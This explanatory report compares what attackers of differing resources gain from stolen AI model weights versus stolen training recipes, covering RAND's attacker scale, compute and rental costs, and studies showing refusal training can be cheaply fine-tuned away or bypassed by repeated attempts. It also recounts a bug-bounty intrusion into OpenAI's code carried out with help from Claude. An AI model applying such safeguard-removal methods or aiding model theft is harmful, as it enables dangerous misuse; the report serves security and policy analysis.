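# Which attackers gain from stolen AI model weights, and which from stolen training recipes

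## What is stolen in each case, and who might steal it?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter plan for combining them, called the architecture. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and has a program gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it requires the weights, the architecture and suitable chips.

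Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, is expensive. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific assessment, puts the cost of developing leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The company that develops a model owns the resulting weights. It also owns the training recipe, the mostly unpublished knowledge its staff gained about how to build a model well.

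A thief can use stolen model weights almost immediately, but most of a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone who can afford a large training run.

### What the weights contain and what they leave out

RAND chose to study weights first because this one set of numbers combines everything that makes a frontier model hard to build: the computing power, the data and the research. A thief can use a stolen copy without any of these inputs, all of which a rival would need to reproduce the weights independently.

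RAND notes that an attacker who has the weights might infer the architecture from their structure, since the way the numbers are arranged follows the way the model combines them. Training methods are harder to recover from the weights, and the best evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most developers of these models keep back the training code and the datasets. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with code for running them but not for training them. People who download such a model can run, study and alter it, but they still lack the training data, the methods the developer used to clean it, and the record of experiments that failed.

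Weights and recipes are not perfectly separate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, observes that access to weights can expose some of the innovations behind them. It therefore treats good protection of the weights as a starting point for protecting the recipe, and adds further measures.

### What a recipe contains and what it leaves out

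Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sort these insights by the stage at which a developer applies them:

- **Pretraining and training.** These insights improve the model before and during the main training run. A better method of cleaning text from the web is an example: the developer gets a more capable model from the same amount of computing.
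- **Post-training.** These are cheaper techniques that a developer applies to a model after the main run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer.
- **Inference and deployment.** These make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Quantization, for instance, means storing each weight with less precision, so that the model takes up less memory.

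"Recipe" only loosely describes the inference and deployment methods in RAND's category, which help anyone run a model they already have, including one they have just stolen. The category excludes computing power, raw data, the weights themselves and public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in training.

A complete recipe contains no trained model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If someone had stolen its core techniques before researchers described them publicly, the thief would have had nothing to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A set of weights is one model, fixed at the moment of the theft, while a good technique can carry over to several generations of models.

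### The attackers

Four kinds of attacker come up repeatedly in discussions of AI theft. Criminals want money, terrorist groups want to do harm, rival companies want a better product, and states want military, economic or intelligence advantages. RAND devised a five-step scale of operational capacity (OC) to compare what these attackers can do. Each step describes an operation by its people, time, money and starting position. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the scale unchanged.

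| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Many hobbyist hackers; skilled hackers making untargeted attempts |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Many professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
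| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
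| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Criminals range from amateurs at OC1 to lone professionals at OC2 and established syndicates at OC3. The only terrorist groups RAND places on the scale are well-resourced organisations, at OC3, but a smaller cell with little money and no skilled hacker would fit the description of OC1 or OC2. Rival companies appear on the scale through industrial espionage, also at OC3, and through employees who carry secrets out. States with strong cyber services occupy OC4 and OC5. The difference between those two levels is partly one of priority, since the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

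OC3 groups together very different attackers. A senior researcher with a grudge has almost no money or hacking infrastructure but can already open the files, while a crime syndicate has money and infrastructure but no such access. RAND put them together because a company must invest about as much to defend against one as against the other, even though the defences only partly overlap. In its 2024 study, RAND scored each type of attack by the most capable actor within a level, so a high score at OC3 may reflect what an insider or a professional gang can do, and does not show that a terrorist organisation could do the same.

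The scale also measures only the ability to steal, not the ability to use what is stolen. A disgruntled employee might take an entire recipe but have no chips to train a model with, while a state with ample data centres might fail to steal one.

### How hard each is to steal

Weights are large, reaching terabytes for a frontier model, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. They can also be kept in a few places, because few of the many people and systems that use a model every day need to read the whole file. A company can therefore keep the file behind interfaces that let users query the model but not copy it. Even at the second of RAND's five security levels for weights, a company stores them only on servers, not on laptops.

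A training recipe is spread across code, design documents, messages between colleagues and the memories of the people who worked on it. Researchers need the details to improve the next model, and engineers need them to run the current one efficiently. RAND remarked in 2024 that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry out of a company in their head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glimpse of a screen.

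The most valuable ideas are often compact. One example is the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture used in modern language models. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an insight of this kind could leak through a conversation at a party. Other parts of a recipe are much harder to steal. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief can't reproduce just from hearing the main idea. "Stealing the recipe" can therefore mean anything from learning one trick to copying a whole code repository, and the claim that recipes are easy to steal is most accurate for individual tricks.

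Twenty experts in AI research and security contributed to the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten of them in person. They judged whether attackers at each OC level could feasibly use each route to the insights, and the researchers converted the combined judgments into scores from one to five. The final catalogue has 44 routes, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Six apply only to insights, mainly because people can communicate an insight in ways that they cannot communicate a file of weights. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000. These routes depend mostly on human and procedural failures at the company and require little technical skill. The participants worried most about employees who talk too freely and insiders who mean to pass secrets on.

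Those ratings are the opinions of a small panel, and each covers one attack vector, a single technique, whereas a real theft usually combines several. An amateur who could carry out one step might therefore not be able to steal everything that matters. RAND's 2024 study of weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, used a similar method and listed 38 vectors. It rated eight of them as realistic only for attackers at OC4 or OC5, so weaker attackers might try many of the others against weights too. The argument that recipes are harder to guard depends less on the number of vectors than on the physical difference between a huge file on a server and an idea that many employees must know.

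Weights are easier to guard than training recipes, but they are still hard to guard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Commercial models must be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitment on security. Neither asset looks safe from an OC5 operation. The difference in difficulty matters more for weaker attackers, but it helps them little. Few of them could use the fragments of know-how they could most plausibly pick up, and the weights, which they could use, are better defended.

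### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Developers have lost control of weights in other ways. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The absence of confirmed thefts is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or extort the owner, and either would tend to leave a public trace. A state would have every reason to keep the theft secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

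Know-how has leaked more visibly. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Executives told staff that April but kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. As far as they knew, the intruder was a private person who was not working for another country, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform law enforcement. The account comes from two anonymous sources and appeared more than a year after the breach. If the executives were right about the hacker, someone without a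 state's resources obtained part of a frontier developer's design knowledge without reaching the weights.

A more recent case went deeper, although it was not a theft. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help them gain access to OpenAI's main code repository, working through OpenAI's reward programme for reporting flaws. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a description of the contents as "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The repository held no model weights, according to *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张), a Chinese-language account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be touching sensitive data, and OpenAI said its review found only limited reading of private code changes and related records. The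 company paid them $6,500.

In the Hacktron case, three people worked for a few days, far less than the ten professionals and several months that define an outside operation at OC3 on RAND's scale. The three were skilled, but an AI system also did part of the work. RAND set its levels in 2024, and they may be out of date, because a team of a given size and budget can probably attack more effectively now. That would help small groups steal either asset, though in this case the code was within reach and the weights were somewhere else.

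Criminals have also shown an interest in AI companies' code. On September 17, 2026, a seller on a criminal forum advertised source code from the French developer Mistral (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). Mistral denied any intrusion, and the code may not have been new, since it closely resembled material that had leaked in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). A company's source code need not include its training methods, so the advertisement is weak evidence of what a stolen recipe would sell for.

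## What must a thief add before weights or a recipe become useful?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen recipe gives the ability to build models. RAND regards some insights as strategically more valuable than any single model, because a technique such as reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps its value from one generation of models to the next.

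How much a thief gains depends on what else the thief has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use one technique from it to fix one weakness. A recipe's value therefore varies enormously from thief to thief, while the value of weights varies less because the thief has to add so little to use them.

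### Running stolen weights

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study of weights, said in an interview that a thief with the weights still needs computing power for inference, some understanding of machine learning, and the exact architecture, which the weights do not always fully reveal (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He said inference cost under half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who runs the model independently avoids the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals.

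The hardware a thief needs to run a stolen model depends mainly on how much memory the model requires. For the model to answer at a reasonable speed, its weights must sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes if each weight occupies 16 bits, one terabyte at 8 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits reduces accuracy somewhat, usually a little at 8 bits and more at 4. The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress.

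The standard machine for this work is a server with eight Nvidia chips. Such servers hold between 0.64 and 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, depending on the chip, according to *musings on reported cost of compute oct 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fits on the server with the most memory and leaves about 0.4 terabytes free. On the one with the least, it fits only at 4 bits, with little room left for long conversations.

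A thief can rent the server instead of buying it. At the end of November 2026, the implied rental price of Nvidia's B200, the chip in the 1.44-terabyte server, was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight of them cost about $76 an hour, $1,800 a day or $55,000 for a month of continuous use. The older H100, eight of which make up the 0.64-terabyte server, is much cheaper. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 per chip-hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, eight chips cost $22 an hour, or about $16,000 a month.

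The software is a smaller obstacle. Free programs for serving language models handle the common architectures, and a competent engineer can set one up. If the developer uses an unusual architecture, the thief needs code that matches it exactly, and one who took only the weights might spend weeks working out the details. In that case, stealing some of the developer's code too would make the weights more useful.

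"Modest hardware" is a fair description of what a trillion-weight model requires, but the largest models will not fit on one server. The LessWrong post expected the larger machines of 2026 to allow models about ten times bigger than those of 2024. A model with ten trillion weights would fill ten terabytes at 8 bits each, and a thief would need about eight B200 servers, with fast connections between them, to run a single copy. This would cost roughly $610 an hour, or $440,000 a month. An amateur could not pay that for long. A crime syndicate could, but it would also need someone able to make the 64 chips work together.

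### Training from a stolen recipe

A simple calculation gives the scale of the other problem. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of the H100's theoretical peak), would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A single eight-chip server would need about 990 years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a stolen recipe made training ten times more efficient, the server would still need about 100 years, which is longer than a thief could wait. A thief with 10,000 chips could use the same recipe to cut the run from about 290 days to 29.

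At the October prices for H100s, the full run costs between $190 million and $245 million, close to the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for Google's Gemini Ultra. The tenfold improvement lowers the cost of the run to between $19 million and $25 million, still about 350 times the cost of running the stolen trillion-weight model on a B200 server for a month.

The table shows how far the budgets in RAND's scale of attackers would go at these prices, although those budgets cover only the theft. It uses the B200 price for running the model and the lower H100 price for training.

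| Money available | Running a stolen trillion-weight model | Share of a run of 10²⁶ operations | Share of the same run with a tenfold better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (OC1) | One server for 13 hours | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| $10,000 (OC2) | One server for 5 days | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| $1 million (OC3) | One server for 18 months | 0.5% | 5% |
| $10 million (OC4) | Ten servers for 18 months | 5% | 53% |
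| $1 billion (OC5) | 1,500 servers for a year | 5 complete runs | 53 complete runs |

Someone who can pay for only 5 per cent of the computing in a training run can still train a smaller model, and a better recipe will improve that model. But training it makes sense only if it beats the models that anyone can download for free.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a disclosure that December by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many of them took "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes post-training. A commenter on the post points out that the largest models may have taken more, since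 the claim covers only "most" of them. If one of those took 3 × 10²⁶, renting the chips would cost at least $570 million.

The 10²⁶ operations in Anthropic's figure already include any savings from its recipe, because Anthropic used that recipe to train these models. A thief with the whole recipe would also need about 10²⁶ operations to reproduce a model at the top of Anthropic's range, not a tenth of that. Given the tenfold improvement, a thief without the recipe might need 10²⁷. The third column of the table therefore applies to copying such a model. The fourth applies to a thief who would have needed 10²⁶ operations with public methods, or to one copying a model that took the developer only 10²⁵.

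Besides renting chips, which is the easiest part to price, the thief has to collect or buy trillions of words of text, since the recipe does not include the data. Training on thousands of chips also goes wrong in ways that training on eight does not, and the thief needs experienced engineers to notice and fix the faults. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) lists some of these faults: the adjustments to the weights can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and the run can become too slow to be worth finishing.

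Developing a model also involves experiments that fail. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure, which many people took for the price of the whole model, leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Not all of that hardware was used for V3, so the model's true cost lies between the two figures. A stolen recipe records what worked, so it would spare the thief part of the research. But the best settings change with the size of the model, the chips and the data, so a thief with different chips or data would have to find some of them again.

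Meanwhile the developer keeps improving its models, so someone who needs 290 days to train a model from last year's recipe will finish more than a year behind. Weights age too, since the developer will soon release something better, but a thief can use them from the first day. Nevo added that ageing matters much less to someone who wants to do harm. A model that is good enough to help with an atrocity will still be good enough after a better one appears.

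Some know-how is useful without a new training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference techniques, which a small team could apply to a model that someone else has trained and published. These techniques can matter a great deal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically at predicting text after their main training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of capability, according to Radar Digital. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results. The chip time this took is not public and may be large at a frontier company. A thief with such a technique needs a good open-weight model and some computing power, which is more than a thief of weights needs but far less than 10²⁶ operations.

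### How much computing a recipe saves

The tenfold improvement in the example is an assumption. Whether it is reasonable depends on how fast recipes improve, because a stolen recipe gives the thief roughly the progress that separates it from their current methods.

The older estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and colleagues. They examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year, or a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period.

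A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k · log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more computing, and b measures the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The researchers estimated k at 0.168, from three families of Meta's Llama models in which the recipe stayed the same while the size changed. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

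The sixfold estimate is uncertain. The three Llama families gave different values of k, which put the annual improvement at fivefold for the first, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for the third. After also accounting for statistical uncertainty, the researchers give a range from one, meaning no progress, to fifty.

If methods improve threefold a year, a recipe that gives a tenfold saving is about two years ahead of the thief's own methods. If they improve sixfold a year, it is about 15 months ahead. Either gap is plausible for a thief who relies on published research and steals from a leading company. A rival only six months behind would save much less, a factor of between 1.7 and 2.4, though that is still a lot of money on a run costing $190 million.

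Progress comes from both better recipes and more training compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, on top of the threefold gain from algorithms. A thief who stole a fresh recipe every year but never acquired more chips would match the leaders' methods but fall behind them in compute by about a factor of five each year.

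### Do small actors get the full saving?

All this assumes that a good recipe saves the same proportion of computing whether the user trains on eight chips or 100,000. Ho and colleagues (2025) made that assumption because they had too little data to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and their results suggest that much of the historical saving was available only to those who trained at large scale.

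A recipe's advantage can be measured with a function f(C). If training with the old method takes C operations, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). f(C) is constant if an improvement helps developers of every size equally, and grows with C if it favours large ones.

The researchers first trained small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements gave less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements not tested in these experiments brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

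They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and found that the gap between the two widened as the models grew. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a more demanding one. If the trend holds up to about 10²² operations, the scale of a notable model in 2023, switching to an early form of transformer increased efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data added a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, they suggest that all the progress in algorithms might amount to a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from better chips over a decade.

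If today's secrets follow the same pattern, a stolen recipe is worth less to a small actor, who can run fewer operations and gains less from the recipe on each one. A small actor would also struggle to tell which parts of the recipe matter. An improvement that greatly helps a large run may make little difference in a small test, so a thief with a few chips could discard the most valuable idea. Improvements also yield less in combination than their separate gains would suggest, so a spy who picks up a dozen tricks in conversation should not expect their benefits to multiply.

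The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 comes from extending a line across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it considerably. Both of the big changes have been public for years, so a small actor already has them. The frontier companies' secrets in 2026 may be mainly changes that help at every scale, or changes that help only at the largest. Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and ran no experiments on data.

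Data may well be the exception. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of the best published recipe and the best published dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on fairly easy questions. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data brought a twelvefold saving in compute, and better model design a 3.7-fold saving. The two improvements were largely independent, so a thief who obtained only the data methods would keep most of their benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has less capacity to waste on bad text. If so, data methods would be the most useful part of a recipe for a thief with little money.

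Still, a run of 10¹⁹ operations takes about seven chip-hours and costs around $19. A twelvefold saving at that scale is real, but the resulting model is nothing like a frontier model. Patel and Han's explanation of the smaller figure for model design also supports the case that recipes favour rich attackers. They think this research mainly made very large runs possible, by preventing the failures that come with more chips, longer runs and bigger models. A small actor who steals these solutions has no use for them, because its runs are too small to have those problems.

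### When running the model is the main expense

The case for weights being more useful to steal than a recipe depends on inference being cheap, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, questions in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He noticed that companies had begun to improve their models by letting them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use. He considers a scenario in which training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the computing used for each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and the thief would still have to pay for all the inference.

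One half of the scenario has not come true. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts how well successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI predicted text before any reinforcement learning, and both companies' models kept improving. A frontier model's weights still contain the results of ever better training. The other half, the rising cost of hard tasks, should be taken seriously, and its effect depends on how much the thief wants to do.

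At the prices used above, renting one B200 server costs about $670,000 a year. A thief who rented 285 of them would spend $190 million a year, as much as the whole training run in the example. A company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need far more than 285, so Ord is right that inference would be most of such a thief's bill and that stealing the weights would remove only the smaller part. That company could probably also have paid for its own training run.

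A single server limits how many tasks a thief can run at once. Suppose, for illustration, that it can handle 500 conversations when the model answers immediately. If each task needs a hundred times as much computing, it can handle five. That is enough for a few people, or for a few AI agents working through long assignments. Replacing a thousand employees with copies of a stolen model would take hundreds of servers, which only actors with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to spend could afford.

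Many of the worst uses do not need a workforce. A person who wants help with one dangerous project can leave a single server working on it for weeks, and Ord notes that users can spend a thousand times the normal amount on a hard problem and very little on easy ones. The training cost this person avoids is also a poor measure of what the weights are worth to them. They could never have paid $190 million, or even $19 million, so the theft gives them something they could not otherwise get, unless a published model would have worked just as well.

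Weights have another advantage even when inference is expensive. Ord observes that a training run works best with all its chips in one data centre, while inference can be spread over many places. A thief with stolen weights can therefore start with one rented server and add others elsewhere as money allows, whereas a thief with a recipe needs thousands of connected chips in one place to produce a first useful model.

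## What do stolen weights add to models anyone can download?

A developer that keeps its weights private can build safeguards around a model as well as into it. Every question passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns, ban users and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups by how much control over the model each one needs. The table uses these groups and adds what happens when someone steals the weights.

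| Safeguard | Example | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the model knows | Leaving text about biological weapons out of the training data | Remains in the weights; the thief must teach the model what is missing |
| Trained behaviour | Refusing harmful requests | Remains in the weights, but the thief can remove it cheaply |
| Controls around the model | Filters on questions and answers | Stays with the developer |
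| Access rules | Banning users, withdrawing the model | Stays with the developer |

Once weights are stolen, the developer cannot restore the lost protections, because anyone with the file can copy it, pass it on and run it on a private system. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent for open-weight models for the same reason.

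A stolen model may have less protection built in than a published one. A developer that intends to publish weights knows that strangers will tamper with them and can prepare for it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it built gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. OpenAI did not make the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. This is only one case, but the incentive is general, because a company that expects to keep the weights on its own servers can rely on the filters it runs there and leave useful biology in the model.

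A thief might also find a version that never refuses requests. Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" copy of OpenAI's o3 in their tests, which complies with requests the public version would refuse. Companies need such copies to find out the most harm a model could do. A model that has finished its main training but not its post-training would also have few safeguards.

### Removing refusals

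If the stolen copy does refuse, the thief has to train the refusals away, which costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. It also cites a 2025 finding by the UK institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes of training can undo safeguards against harmful behaviour.

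Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much danger the refusals had been holding back. They took Meta's Llama-3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. They then compared each model before and after removing its safeguards, using two measures:

- **Accuracy (A)** is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them.
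- **Compliance (R)** is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The researchers wrote a new set for this purpose, with 283 requests on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks.

They multiplied the two to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability":

E = A × R

A model has an E of zero if it always refuses, however much knowledge it has, or if it has no knowledge, even if it always complies. The "safety gap" is the rise in E when someone removes the safeguards.

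Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent and hardly changed accuracy. On the biology questions, accuracy ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest (guessing would give 25 per cent). If both complied with 95 per cent of requests, the small model would score 0.52 and the large one 0.81 (accuracy multiplied by compliance). With safeguards in place, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. Tests of the public version therefore don't show how much more dangerous larger models are once their safeguards are removed, and a frontier model is much larger than any in this experiment.

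The researchers did most of this work on a single eight-chip H100 server, which costs about $22 an hour to rent. The 405-billion-parameter model needed a separate set-up. After further training, answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the decline was smaller for larger models. A second published method, which involves no training, left the quality of answers almost unchanged.

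E is only a rough proxy. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may not be true. A model can also score well on a multiple-choice test without being able to guide someone through a real attack. The study covers two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards. The most important finding here, that refusals hide knowledge without deleting it, does not depend on the exact numbers.

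### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss by training it for harm. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on chips, but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own training methods.

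The researchers easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

The training made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all. The modified model scored above 20 per cent, the researchers' estimate of an expert's score. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than the helpful-only o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser.

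On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its extra training. After that training, gpt-oss was the strongest of the group overall, with a clear lead on a new test built from unpublished protocols, but the researchers had not given the other models the same training. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

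The researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. It stayed below o3 throughout. In simulated networks, every model tested failed completely without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general faults, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

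That part of the study is now out of date. By July 2026, AISI was testing open models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11, then stalled. Open models fell short in 2025 because they lacked the general ability to carry out long tasks, and they have since become much better at it.

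The biology comparison roughly measures what a theft would have added in August 2025. An attacker who stole o3 and removed its refusals would have had roughly the helpful-only o3, while one who downloaded gpt-oss and trained it intensively would have had the modified version. The difference between the two models was small. Most of the modified model's improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so even an attacker with less money could have achieved much of it.

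But OpenAI had a more dangerous model than o3 at the time. The company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as "High" in biology, meaning that it might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that line. A thief would have preferred ChatGPT Agent, and could also have given it the same specialist training. OpenAI designed the study to decide whether to publish gpt-oss, and had an interest in the answer. The study probably understates what theft would have added.

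### Safeguards that might survive a theft

If a developer filters dangerous text out of the training data, a thief can't uncover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals. The thief has to collect the material and train the model on it.

How well this holds depends on how strict the filter is. Wallace and colleagues tested their own filter by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini that had its refusals removed. gpt-oss had seen half as much text from the datasets they had reduced, but the two models did about equally well in biology, perhaps because most facts appear in many documents. Filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, where models trained without the dangerous text resisted later attempts to teach it to them.

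A model with a browser can look up what even a strict filter kept out of its training data, and OpenAI's earlier work found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Text about making a pathogen more harmful is fairly distinct from other text, but hacking draws on the same programming and problem-solving that customers pay for, so a developer could not filter it out without ruining the product.

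Another approach, training the refusals in so deeply that further training cannot easily remove them, has worked poorly so far. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a second study by Qi and colleagues, which found that small changes in the attacker's training settings could be enough to defeat two such "tamper-resistant" methods. In its July 2026 evaluation, AISI wrote that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and that no current approach guarantees safety, though several used together could meaningfully reduce the risk. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's testers, who got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

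### Closed models can lose their refusals too

Attackers can also get a frontier model without refusals by means other than theft. Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples while the weights stay on the company's servers. Qi and colleagues carried out the $0.20 attack that Gomes describes on an open Llama model and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes concludes that limiting who can download weights does not fix the more basic weakness.

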